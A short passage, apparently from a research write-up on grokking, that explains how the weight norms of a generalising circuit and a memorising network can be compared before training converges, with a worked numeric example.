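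Some efficiency comparisons are possible before convergence, because a circuit's current norm is an upper bound on the norm it needs to produce its current logits. Suppose a stopped run contains almost only a generalising circuit, with a norm of 35, and a memorising network that has passed the two-start test on the same n has a norm of 40 at equal logits. The generalising circuit is probably more efficient, since further training could only widen the gap. If its norm were 45, the comparison would be inconclusive, because its norm might still fall below 40.
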